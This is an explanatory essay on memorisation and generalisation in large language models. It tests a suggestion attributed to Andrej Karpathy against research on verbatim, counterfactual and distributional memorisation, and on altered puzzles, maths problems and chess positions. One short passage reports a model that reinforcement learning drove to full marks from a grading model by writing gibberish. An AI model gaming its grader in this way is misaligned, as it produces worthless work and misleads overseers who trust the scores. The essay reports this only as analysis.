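# Memorisation and generalisation in large language models, and their effect on behaviour with unfamiliar inputs

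## The claim that models would do better if they memorised less

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict how text continues. It memorises a good deal of that text, meaning that it stores information about particular training examples beyond what the general patterns in the data would supply. It also learns to generalise, meaning that it uses patterns that hold across cases to perform correctly on cases outside the training data. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, suggested that models would do better if they memorised less.

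In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy suggested that models might do better if they memorised less. Patel had objected that evolution gives animals a method for finding knowledge, whereas training on internet text gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that such training does two unrelated things. It fills the network with knowledge, and it builds "little circuits and algorithms", including those for in-context learning (picking up a pattern from the text of the current conversation). He thought the knowledge was probably holding the networks back, because they sometimes rely on it too much. He said that agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, are poor at going beyond the material that exists on the internet, which he called the data manifold, and that with "less knowledge or less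 memory, maybe they would be better". He wanted researchers to find ways to remove some of the knowledge while keeping a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

Karpathy cited no experiment for this, and he hedged it with "maybe" and "probably". It is still an informed hunch, and it may influence practice. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (May 2026) reported that he was joining the Anthropic team that runs the stage of training he was talking about.

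### How training puts knowledge into a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The parameters are the numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities, and training adjusts them. Karpathy estimated that the largest current models have about a trillion parameters.

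Pre-training is the first stage and by far the largest. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens, mostly from the internet, and at each position adjusts the parameters so as to lower the loss:

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

The training loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct next token. After "12 × 12 =", a network that has memorised the line and one that does the multiplication get the same low loss, provided both put nearly all their probability on "144". When a passage follows no rule, as with a telephone number, the network can lower the loss only by memorising it. Karpathy made the same point in a July 2024 post, reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog (Willison, 2024). He compared pre-training to a closed-book exam in which the candidate must recite arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words.

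Pre-training yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on example conversations, and it begins to respond as an assistant. Karpathy told Patel how surprised he was that a little of this training changes a model's style so quickly while leaving the knowledge from pre-training in place. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem perhaps a hundred times without needing worked examples. A program compares the final answers with the correct one, and training makes every token of the successful attempts more likely, including those in wrong turns.

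Nanochat, a small chatbot whose complete code Karpathy published in October 2025, has about 561 million parameters. According to Willison, its default recipe uses about 24 gigabytes of web text for pre-training, then 568,000 examples in an intermediate stage and only 21,400 for supervised fine-tuning. Most of what such a model could memorise therefore comes from pre-training.

A program produces text by sampling, which means drawing one token from the model's probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. A setting called the temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw by replacing each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the most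 likely token. Temperature changes the output but nothing stored in the model, so monotonous output alone is not evidence of how much the model has memorised.

### What counts as an unfamiliar input

"Off the data manifold" is a loose phrase. An off-distribution input is an input of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data, and it can be so in quite different respects:

- New numbers in a known template: a school problem about two trains, with speeds of 83 and 47 in place of 60 and 40.
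- One changed condition in a known puzzle: the farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage has a boat that holds all three.
- A changed rule: addition in base 9, where 27 + 65 makes 103.
- A context unlike any training text: a model talks to a copy of itself for thirty turns.

When only the numbers in a problem change, a memorised answer no longer works, but the usual method still does. The altered ferry puzzle is trickier, because nearly every word matches the familiar version but the familiar seven-crossing solution is now wrong. Base 9 arithmetic uses the ordinary procedure with one constant changed, so the carry comes at nine. The thirty-turn conversation has no correct answer, so "doing worse" there has to mean something like looping or giving increasingly similar replies.

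Memorisation is an obvious possible explanation for the ferry puzzle, but a less obvious one for a case that Karpathy himself described to Patel. Developers had used one language model to mark another's mathematical solutions, and trained the second by reinforcement learning to earn high marks. Its marks jumped to 100%, but its solutions began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". Karpathy attributed the perfect marks to the marking model never having seen anything like this in training. The marking model had no well-known answer to recite, yet it still failed. Some failures on unfamiliar inputs may therefore have little to do with memorised content, and a model that memorised less might be just as prone to them.

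A model can be more robust than another and still perform worse on altered inputs. Robustness is how little performance falls when inputs shift. Suppose model A solves 90% of familiar problems and 60% of altered ones, while model B solves 55% and 50%. B is more robust, since it loses 5 points where A loses 30, but A is still the better choice for altered problems because it solves more of them.

This matters because cutting memorisation could improve robustness without improving performance on altered problems. If part of A's 90% came from reciting known answers, removing those answers might lower the familiar score to 70% and leave the altered score at 60%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 10. Karpathy said that models with less memory might be *better* away from familiar text. To support that claim, the model with less memorisation would have to score above 60% on the altered problems.

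### The argument in five premises

Karpathy made his case in passing, over the best part of an hour. Written out in full, and extended to the repetitive output that Patel asked him about, the argument is as follows:

1. Models memorise a great deal.
2. They fall back on what they have memorised when inputs shift.
3. Stored patterns compete with general mechanisms, and sometimes win where the general mechanism would have given the right answer.
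4. Attractor states (patterns of output that generation reaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances) and collapsed variety are signs of the same fault.
5. Developers can reduce memory without loss of general ability.

Therefore, less memorisation would make models more robust.

Karpathy stated premise 1 outright, telling Patel that language models can reproduce a completely random string of characters after one or two rounds of training on it, which no person could do after a single reading. Patel calculated how much models store on average. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives some 0.07 bits of parameter storage for each token of training text. The model's working memory for the current conversation takes up about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed that a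 model retains only "a hazy recollection" of its training text, and that it will answer questions about a book far better when the chapter is in its working memory. Exact recall of some strings is compatible with such a low average if storage is uneven, with some passages kept word for word and next to nothing kept of most others.

He also states premise 2, qualified with "sometimes", and supports it with his experience of writing nanochat. The program trains on eight processors at once, which must pool their calculations after each step. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, has a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine. The coding models he tried kept recommending the standard component. They also added defensive error-handling that he did not want and used outdated functions. He thought they had too much memory of the typical ways of doing things on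 the internet. The same models were useful for a routine report and for translating part of the program into Rust, a language with plenty of public code.

This evidence soon became dated. In February 2026, Willison records, Karpathy said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By March he had an agent running hundreds of experiments on how to train nanochat itself. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that in one night an agent found adjustments to his training setup for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that he had missed in months of tuning by hand. That April, Karpathy attributed the progress in coding to tests that can mark code automatically, which suit reinforcement learning, and to the commercial value that draws developers' effort to the field. Neither explanation involves models memorising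 less. The comparison with October is imperfect, because searching for a better score differs from writing code to an unusual design, and later models may have had nanochat in their training data. But the improvement suggests that a large memory was not the main limit on agents' work with code.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Karpathy never quite states. He says that models are "distracted" by their memory of training documents, which implies that something better was available to them, but that needs to be shown. Perhaps a model uses the standard component because it has no working procedure for reasoning about a custom one, in which case deleting the memory would produce a different wrong answer. One of Karpathy's own remarks fits this reading at least as well, because it describes a missing skill. When Patel asked why models could not add a published technique to nanochat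 correctly, Karpathy replied that they know the technique but do not know how to fit it to the assumptions of an unfamiliar program.

Karpathy's comparison with people does not settle the matter either. Patel had observed that small children remember almost nothing but learn languages with ease, and Karpathy agreed that poor memory is an advantage because it forces people to look for patterns. If so, limiting memory *during* learning produces better general mechanisms. It does not follow that removing memories from a finished model would do the same, because the model would still lack any mechanisms it had failed to form. A developer who wanted to act on the argument would need to know which of these interventions it supports.

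Premise 4 is not Karpathy's. He did complain that models' output had collapsed in variety, giving the example that ChatGPT seems to have about three jokes. But when Patel asked whether removing memory would help prevent this, Karpathy said he was not sure and called it "almost like a separate axis". His tentative explanation for the collapse was that most of the tasks people want from models do not demand diversity, so developers have little reason to preserve it. The argument depends on premise 4 only for cases like the thirty-turn conversation, not for altered puzzles or unusual code.

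Karpathy presents the remaining premise, premise 5, as a research aim and a forecast. He expects that a cognitive core of about a billion parameters could eventually hold a productive conversation and look up the facts it lacks. He says today's models are so large because the average internet document is rubbish and most of a model's capacity goes on compressing it, so better data would allow a much smaller model. In 2024, however, he had also said that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, so developers first need large models to rewrite the data into a cleaner form. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), which proposes holding rare facts in a separate bank of parameters, notes that there are only limited results on whether knowledge and reasoning can be disentangled at all.

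Karpathy says the core should keep a basic curriculum and lose the esoteric material, because a model that had to look everything up could not think in its head. This partly answers the objection that knowledge is itself a part of intelligence. But the proposal does not fit well with his main example, the trouble with nanochat. That trouble came from the most ordinary way of pooling calculations across processors, which is so common that a model could learn it as a regularity without storing any one program. Deleting esoteric facts would not have removed the model's habit of using it.

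## What counts as memorisation, and how it is measured

Karpathy complained that coding models kept recommending PyTorch's standard component for pooling calculations. Whether that habit counts as memorisation depends on the definition, and researchers use at least four. A telephone number that occurs in one document and that a model can repeat exactly is memorised under all four. The definitions give different results for proverbs, well-known facts and standard methods, which are closer to the habit Karpathy described.

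### Verbatim memorisation

A model has memorised a passage verbatim if, given the opening, it continues the passage word for word. To test for this, a researcher might take 112 tokens of training text, give the model the first 64 and compare the next 48 it generates with the original. In the strict version of the test, the model always generates the most likely token, and all 48 must match. The lengths are set by convention, and openings and continuations of 32 or 50 tokens are common.

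Other researchers calculate how likely the model is to produce the continuation when the program samples:

P(continuation | opening) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₄₈

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ that of the second given the first, and so on. The product is 0.62 for a passage in which every correct token has a probability of 0.99, and 0.006 for one in which every correct token has a probability of 0.9. Both passages pass the strict test, because the correct token is the most likely one at every position, but a user sampling at a temperature of 1 would see the second passage about once in 157 attempts.

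A model can get 48 tokens right because they are predictable, even if it has not memorised them. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) therefore also requires the continuation to be much more likely after its own opening than after other openings. The researchers tested this with 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the continuations that met the usual criterion failed the added one. The failure rate was highest for four-token names, but even among passages that occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed. These percentages depend on a cut-off that the researchers set separately for each model, using text known to be easy to predict. A low score on this measure shows only that the model does not need that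 particular opening. For example, one low-scoring continuation completed the name of Leon Jaworski, the Watergate prosecutor, which the model must have learned from somewhere.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation is how much better models do on an example when it was in their training data than when it was not:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

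Suppose three models trained with a local news report correctly predict 80%, 76% and 78% of its tokens, while three models trained without it predict 42%, 38% and 40%. The averages are 78% and 40%, so the score is 0.38. For a stock-market notice written from a template, the averages might be 94% and 91%. The models predict the notice better than the news report, but the notice's score is only 0.03.

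Training a new set of models for every example would take far too much compute. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) instead trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of some two million news documents, so that about 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not. An old report printed all in capitals scored 0.65, a story about a suspended Texas student 0.28, and a templated notice about share options 0.04. Although the models were trained on their data 60 times over, 85% of documents never scored above 0.2. Among the 38,000 or so documents with near-duplicates, scores tended to be lower the more near-duplicates a document had (a correlation of −0.39), because models trained without the document had usually been trained on a close copy. Very difficult documents also scored low, since even the models trained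 on them failed to learn them.

The counterfactual and verbatim approaches can rank the same strings in opposite orders. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on an artificial language whose grammar they had written. They followed a common string, a less common one and a rare one. In the first measure, a string counted as memorised once the model reproduced it well enough to pass a fixed threshold. The model memorised the common string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the other two after 10 and 12. The counterfactual measure gave the reverse order. A model that had never seen the common string could learn most of its patterns from other strings, so training on that string added little at first.

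Ghosh and colleagues use the analogy of an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker can predict much of it from knowing the language, and so has less to memorise. They therefore propose a stricter measure, which counts a string as memorised only once the model predicts it better than a model trained without it does at any point in its training.

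### Memorisation as stored bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by compression. If a model gives a passage the probability p, a program can use the model to encode the passage in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a shorter code. To separate memorisation from generalisation, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of such text:

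stored bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with whichever of the two models predicts the passage better

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 bits with the trained model, the trained model has stored 140 bits of information about it. If the passage takes 230 bits with the trained model, that model has stored no information about it.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and a 64-token string carried 704. As they added strings, the total information a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

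At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could hold about 250 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes. Spread over its 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.017 bits per token, about a quarter of the figure Patel calculated from the raw size of the parameters. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity experiment had 20 million parameters. The experiment also used far more repetition than ordinary pre-training, with each string repeated about 500 times when the dataset contained four million strings. The 3.6-bit figure therefore describes what a model can store under intensive training, and a model may store much less when it trains on most web pages only once.

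Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. When the training set was very small, models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. Once the training set exceeded their capacity, at around 100,000 passages, they stored less about each passage and began to do better on new text. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, and so learns general patterns. With the largest training sets, the models completed passages they had trained on about as often as passages they had never seen, so all their remaining successes on the verbatim test were due to generalisation.

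It would be wrong to conclude that models generalise only when they run out of room. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer networks to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed prime. They first measured capacity with random answers and found 0.785 bits per parameter, far below the figure of Morris and colleagues, so the number depends on the network, the task and the training. Some networks that had much more capacity than they needed to memorise the training set still generalised at once. Song and Ye explain this by speed. Larger networks memorise faster, and only above a certain size did a network consistently memorise its training examples before it had learned the rule. (Whether memorising first helps or harms the later learning is a separate question.)

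### Distributional memorisation

A model's answers can also follow the frequencies of its training data without reproducing any document. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, call this distributional memorisation and measure it with a rank correlation:

distributional memorisation = rank correlation between log P(answer phrase | question phrase) according to training-data counts and the same quantity according to the model

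One measure of memorisation is the rank correlation between a model's probabilities and how often related phrases from questions and answers occur together in its training documents. Suppose three such pairs occur together in 5%, 20% and 60% of the documents that contain the question phrase. If the model gives the three answer phrases probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the two rankings match and the correlation is 1. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a token-by-token version, which predicts each token from the longest preceding string that occurs anywhere in the training data.

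Wang and colleagues applied their measure to Pythia, a family of models whose training data are public. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for multiple-choice exam questions and statistically insignificant for translation. As the models grew, the correlation rose only for trivia, although performance improved on all the tasks.

The measure has two weaknesses as a test of memorisation. A model may do better on common material because it has had more examples to generalise from, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge when they plot accuracy against frequency. They also define generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so a model that produced random probabilities would count as generalising, because its probabilities would not follow the training data.

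### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases in which a model gives a correct or fluent response.

| Case | Verbatim test | Counterfactual score for one document | Stored bits | Follows training frequencies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proverb | Pass | Near zero | Depends on the reference model | Probably |
| "Paris is the capital of France" | Pass | Near zero | Depends on the reference model | Probably |
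| The multiplication table | Pass | Near zero | None, if the reference model can multiply | Possibly |
| A standard method applied to new numbers | Not applicable | Near zero | None, if the reference model knows the method | In the method, not the numbers |
| A paraphrase of a training passage | Fail | Small, if measured on the paraphrase | Possibly some | Weakly |

Removing one document that contains the proverb or the fact about Paris makes no difference, because thousands of others contain it too. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues meant to leave out such common knowledge, and gave "Paris is a city in France" as an example. But no rule of English or geography yields the name of a capital, so a model that can give it must have stored it. The stored-bits measure depends on the reference model. The difference between the two models is zero if the reference model was trained on a wide range of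 web text, because it has stored the fact too, but positive if the reference model has learned only grammar. The counterfactual definition is also too narrow for Karpathy's proposal, since even an esoteric fact scores near zero once enough pages repeat it.

A model that correctly answers 7 × 8 may have recalled the answer or worked it out. Morris and colleagues give the example of 2¹⁰⁰, whose 31-digit value a model might have seen in training but might also calculate. New problems help to distinguish recall from calculation. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model that multiplies such pairs reliably is unlikely to have seen most of the answers. For the multiplication table, researchers have to examine how the model's weights produce the answer.

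Applying a standard method to new numbers counts as generalisation under three of the definitions, even if a person might call it rote learning. By the same reasoning, the models that recommended the standard PyTorch component were generalising, but too broadly.

A verbatim test can also miss memorisation, because a model can retain a passage's content but paraphrase it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring how much training on one document improved accuracy on another. Training on one report of a turkey recall raised accuracy on a different outlet's report by 0.04, compared with 0.21 on the report itself. However, most of the effects they found came from shared wording, and they noted that testing true paraphrases would need new datasets.

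### What makes models memorise more

Gan, Ren and colleagues' survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) covers the basic findings, which date from 2022. Lee and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data made models reproduce less of that data. Kandpal and colleagues found that removing duplicates also made private text much harder to extract. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation was more widespread than researchers had believed, and warned that it would probably get worse as models grew.

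According to Gan and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can assemble a memorised passage from several partly overlapping ones, so deleting only exact copies does not fully prevent memorisation. Near-duplicates raise verbatim memorisation but lower the counterfactual score of each copy, so the effect of repetition depends on the definition used.

Model size has a similarly mixed effect. Tiwari and colleagues found that larger models could reproduce more training passages, including more that met their stricter criterion. But the passages that met it generally made up a smaller share of the total, which suggests that much of the growth came from better prediction of common text. Morris and colleagues found that models store more about each passage as their parameter count increases and less as the training set grows, so a developer who enlarges both may see little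 change in how much the model stores about each passage.

Tiwari and colleagues also found more memorised passages when they used longer prompts, of up to 400 tokens. The effect was smaller for names, which often need little context. A longer prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the extra passages it reveals were already memorised. A short prompt can therefore miss text that the model has stored.

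The evidence on redundancy, meaning how predictable each part of a text is from the rest, is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, tested Pythia models on about 10,000 passages and reported that some 79% of the memorised ones had low redundancy. Establishing a link would also require knowing how common low redundancy was among the other passages. Yet the paper's abstract concludes that *more* redundant content is more memorable. Disturbing the opening lowered the scores of memorised passages by 0.6 and those of the others by only 0.01, but passages that a model could already barely reproduce had little room to fall. The high counterfactual scores of foreign-language, tabular and all-capitals documents better support the idea that unusual text needs memorising. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) likewise found that rare tokens predict the kind of memorisation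 it calls recollection, which probably overlaps heavily with the counterfactual kind.

### Rewording tests on code models

Developers often do not disclose their training data, so researchers cannot always tell which test questions a model has already seen. In *Learned or Memorized?*, a study of code models, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tried to detect memorisation without that information. They reasoned that performance on a memorised item should collapse after a small change to the wording, while performance on an item the model can handle without memorisation should decline gradually. In their illustration, GPT-4o's ability to complete a Shakespeare poem fell abruptly as they corrupted the text, while its performance on a recent BBC article declined more slowly.

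One study tested eight open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on 19 benchmarks. The researchers paraphrased the instructions for tasks written in English and gave the variables random names in tasks written in code. They made five increasingly altered versions of each item and collected three answers to each. The score was the largest fall in performance from one version to the next.

Scores were below 0.3 for summarising code and mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing software tests. StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, much higher than the other models. Scores were surprisingly low on two benchmarks that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data. They were 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws.

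The StarCoder result is the easiest to interpret because the study lists APPS among that model's training data. But the study also lists CodeContest, where StarCoder showed no comparable peak, so exposure to a benchmark evidently does not always produce a high memorisation score. Djiré and colleagues point out that a model can also score high without exposure, because it may fail on the reworded version simply from understanding the problem poorly.

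Low scores are just as ambiguous, so those on Defects4J and CVEFixes do not establish that the models generalise on these benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that a model may have seen an item so many times that it tolerates small changes while still relying on memory, which could explain the low scores. The scoring method could also explain them. A model whose performance fell from 100% to 20% in four equal steps would score only 0.2, and one that gave the same verdict on every program, right or wrong, would score zero.

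Even a direct comparison of seen and unseen problems would have limits. If the two sets are equally difficult, the gap in performance measures the benefit of having seen the problems. But the model may still rely on memorised solutions to similar problems when it solves the unseen ones, and the gap doesn't show whether forgetting the seen ones would help.

### The defensible version of premise 1

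Premise 1, that models memorise a great deal, is true in absolute terms. Even a few bits per parameter would give a large model room for many gigabytes, and some passages can be recovered word for word. But the amount memorised is a small share of the training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well an outsider could tell, from a model's loss on a passage, whether the passage was in its training data, and checked it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. For models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that the outsider would do no better than guess on an average passage. Llama 3 was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

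Premise 1 is therefore true if it means that models store detailed information about a minority of their training passages, especially repeated or unusual ones. Counts of verbatim matches overstate this storage, because they include text that a model could have predicted without having seen it. Karpathy's complaint, though, was mostly about typical ways of doing things. If premise 1 also covers those, it is still true, but then much of what counts as memory consists of regularities that models also use to handle new cases.

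## Reciting the familiar answer to a changed question

Premise 2 of the argument holds that models fall back on what they have memorised when inputs shift. The usual evidence is a fall in score when well-known problems are slightly altered. The wrong answers themselves are better evidence, because the altered problems may simply be harder, and a model that had memorised nothing would also fail on harder problems. Recitation means giving the stored answer to a familiar question when someone has changed the question so that this answer is wrong. A model that recites should therefore respond to the altered question with the right answer to the original.

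### One altered puzzle, worked through

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, give a school problem about a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water. It spends 8 hours sailing downstream from A to B, with a current of 3 km/h. How long does it take to return? The usual solution runs:

speed downstream = 15 + 3 = 18 km/h

distance = 18 × 8 = 144 km

speed upstream = 15 − 3 = 12 km/h

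time to return = 144 ÷ 12 = 12 hours

They then changed "sailing" to "drifting". A drifting boat moves only as fast as the current, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km, and the return takes 24 ÷ 12 = 2 hours. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers), gave 12 hours for both versions.

An answer of 1.6 hours would have been just as wrong as 12 hours, but unrelated to the original problem. A pupil would get 1.6 hours by working out the 24 km correctly and then forgetting the current on the way back (24 ÷ 15). To get 12 hours, o1 had to treat the drifting boat as if it were under power.

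A wrong answer that matches the original question's answer does not prove that the model had stored it. o1 worked through every line of the calculation, so it had evidently carried over the method rather than the number 12. Like the coding models that kept recommending PyTorch's standard component, it may have generalised too broadly. Some matches also happen by chance, especially when there are few possible answers, so researchers need to know how often wrong answers match when recitation is unlikely.

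One result hints that o1 could have solved the problem. Its answer took into account that the boat had no power when the question described the boat as both floating and drifting, but not when the question used only one of those words.

### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which first circulated in 2023. They took eleven tasks and changed a usually unstated assumption in each, such as which way the directions point in a spatial problem. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks, a term unrelated to counterfactual memorisation. GPT-4 and the other commercial models they tested did much worse on these versions, with or without a prompt to reason step by step.

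A model might do badly because it has not understood the new rule. To test for this, *Reasoning or Reciting?* included a separate comprehension check. GPT-4 usually passed it, so it had grasped the changed conditions but could not work under them reliably. The models still mostly did better than random guessing, and Wu and colleagues concluded that they had some abstract skill but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer.

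A gap in accuracy does not show what the wrong answers were. Take the base 9 sum 27 + 65, whose correct answer is 103. A model that answers 92 has worked in ordinary base 10, so its error matches the answer to the familiar question. A model that answers 93 has carried correctly in the first column but failed to apply base 9 in the second. Both errors lower the score by the same amount, but only the first is evidence of recitation. The scores are also dated, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

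### Changing a condition in an elementary puzzle

The boat problem illustrates RoR-Bench, which Yan and colleagues built from pairs of original and altered problems in Chinese. Seventeen annotators collected puzzles from the internet, mostly brain teasers and children's reasoning problems. They changed as few words as they could while ensuring that the new version needed a different solution. They could not change only the numbers, because models were known to cope with that. In one of the 158 pairs of text problems, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

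Every model did far worse on the altered problems, with an average fall of 52 percentage points. Scores fell from 86% to 30% for o1 and from 86% to 23% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% on the altered problems with extended reasoning and 27% without it. Bad luck on a single attempt does not explain the fall either, since o1 reached only 43% even when a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

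Yan and colleagues attribute these falls to recitation, but they marked each answer only as right or wrong and did not count how many wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem. They base their case on the fact that many of the problems are no harder after the change. The problem about cars driving apart, for example, needs no arithmetic. They used another model, GPT-4o, to mark the answers. Unless they told it not to question the official answers, it would dispute the altered problem even though it had been given the correct answer.

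The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not describe current systems.

### Counting the recited answers in mathematics

Researchers have altered mathematics problems in two main ways. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) uses templates to change the names and numbers in school problems, so the familiar method still works. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared such changes with ones that make the familiar method fail. They also counted the errors that repeated the original answer, which *RoR-Bench* did not do.

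Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American school competitions. The original method still solved the "simple" version but not the "hard" one, and both had a new answer. The table gives the results for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version | Errors on hard version that repeat the original answer |
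|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 32% | 10% | 18 of 251 |

Across the 18 models, 3% to 16% of errors on the hard versions repeated the original answer. The range was 0% to 8% on the simple versions, which gives a rough idea of how many matches to expect when the old method still works. o1-mini failed 44 more hard versions than originals, but only nine of its errors repeated the original answer, so recited final answers can explain at most about a fifth of the drop in its score. Much of the rest is probably due to the added difficulty, since the students wrote the hard versions to require deeper mathematics.

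The count misses errors in which the model carries over the original question but not the original answer. In one original problem, the model had to find all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the answer was 5. The altered version changed the equation and required only the smallest such number, which is 10. In a quarter of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, as the original question would have required. These errors did not count as matches because the answer given was not 5.

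Huang and colleagues therefore read through 20 errors from each of two models. They judged that memorisation had caused about 40% of o1-mini's errors (eight) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (five). These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, and when a wrong solution uses a familiar method, a reader cannot always tell whether the model recalled it or chose it badly. Almost no solutions repeated an earlier one word for word. More often, a model overlooked the changed condition and continued as if the problem were unchanged.

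As models improve, recitation can make up a larger share of their errors even as it becomes rarer. Matching errors were 15% of o1-mini's errors and 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's, but o1-mini made half as many of them. Better models make fewer algebra mistakes, so misread conditions account for a larger share of the errors that remain.

### Chess positions far from known games

Researchers can use chess to vary how familiar a problem is to a model without access to its training data, because public databases show which positions are common in play. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compares three sets of 500 positions. The first set contains known openings, each of which had occurred in at least 1,000 games in a database of master play. For the second, the researchers made ten random legal moves for each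 side from the starting position and kept only positions absent from the database. For the third, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side at random on the board.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, at their lowest reasoning settings. Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to recommend one move. A strong chess program measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers capped losses at 1,000 and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

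| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known openings | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| After ten random moves a side | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

Claude's rate of illegal moves on the random positions is partly due to the set-up. Two hundred of its answers hit a length limit because it began to reason in text when the prompt allowed only a short reply. Without those answers, the rate falls to 54%.

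The illegal moves are stronger evidence than the average losses. A random position may be harder to play well, but the rules are the same in every position, and a program can check a move against them in a fixed number of steps. A model that had fully learned the rules should not break them more often because the pieces are in unusual places. However, the models read the board from a compressed line of text, and they may misread an unusual line and apply the right rules to the wrong board. Pleiss and colleagues did not test this explanation.

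None of this shows recitation. Recitation in chess would be a move that is standard in a similar known position but wrong in this one, and the researchers did not count such moves. The randomly placed pieces hardly resemble any known position, so the model has no obvious familiar answer to recite. In one example the player's king was in check, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) proposed moves that ignored the check. The models failed to apply a general rule, which is a different error from reciting a stored answer.

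Whether reasoning helps more in familiar or unfamiliar chess positions depends on the measure. Pleiss and colleagues compared GPT-5's play with minimal and moderate reasoning. Moderate reasoning lowered the average loss per move from about 51 to 12 in known openings, and from about 846 to 299 in random positions. The ratio between the two losses rose from 16 to 25, and from this they suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model exploit what it has memorised. But the gap between them shrank from about 795 points to 287, and GPT-5 wrote five times as much text on the random positions. It still played those positions poorly, losing about the value of a knight or bishop per move, but its absolute improvement was much larger there, where memorised games were least useful.

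### Familiar riddles without the trick

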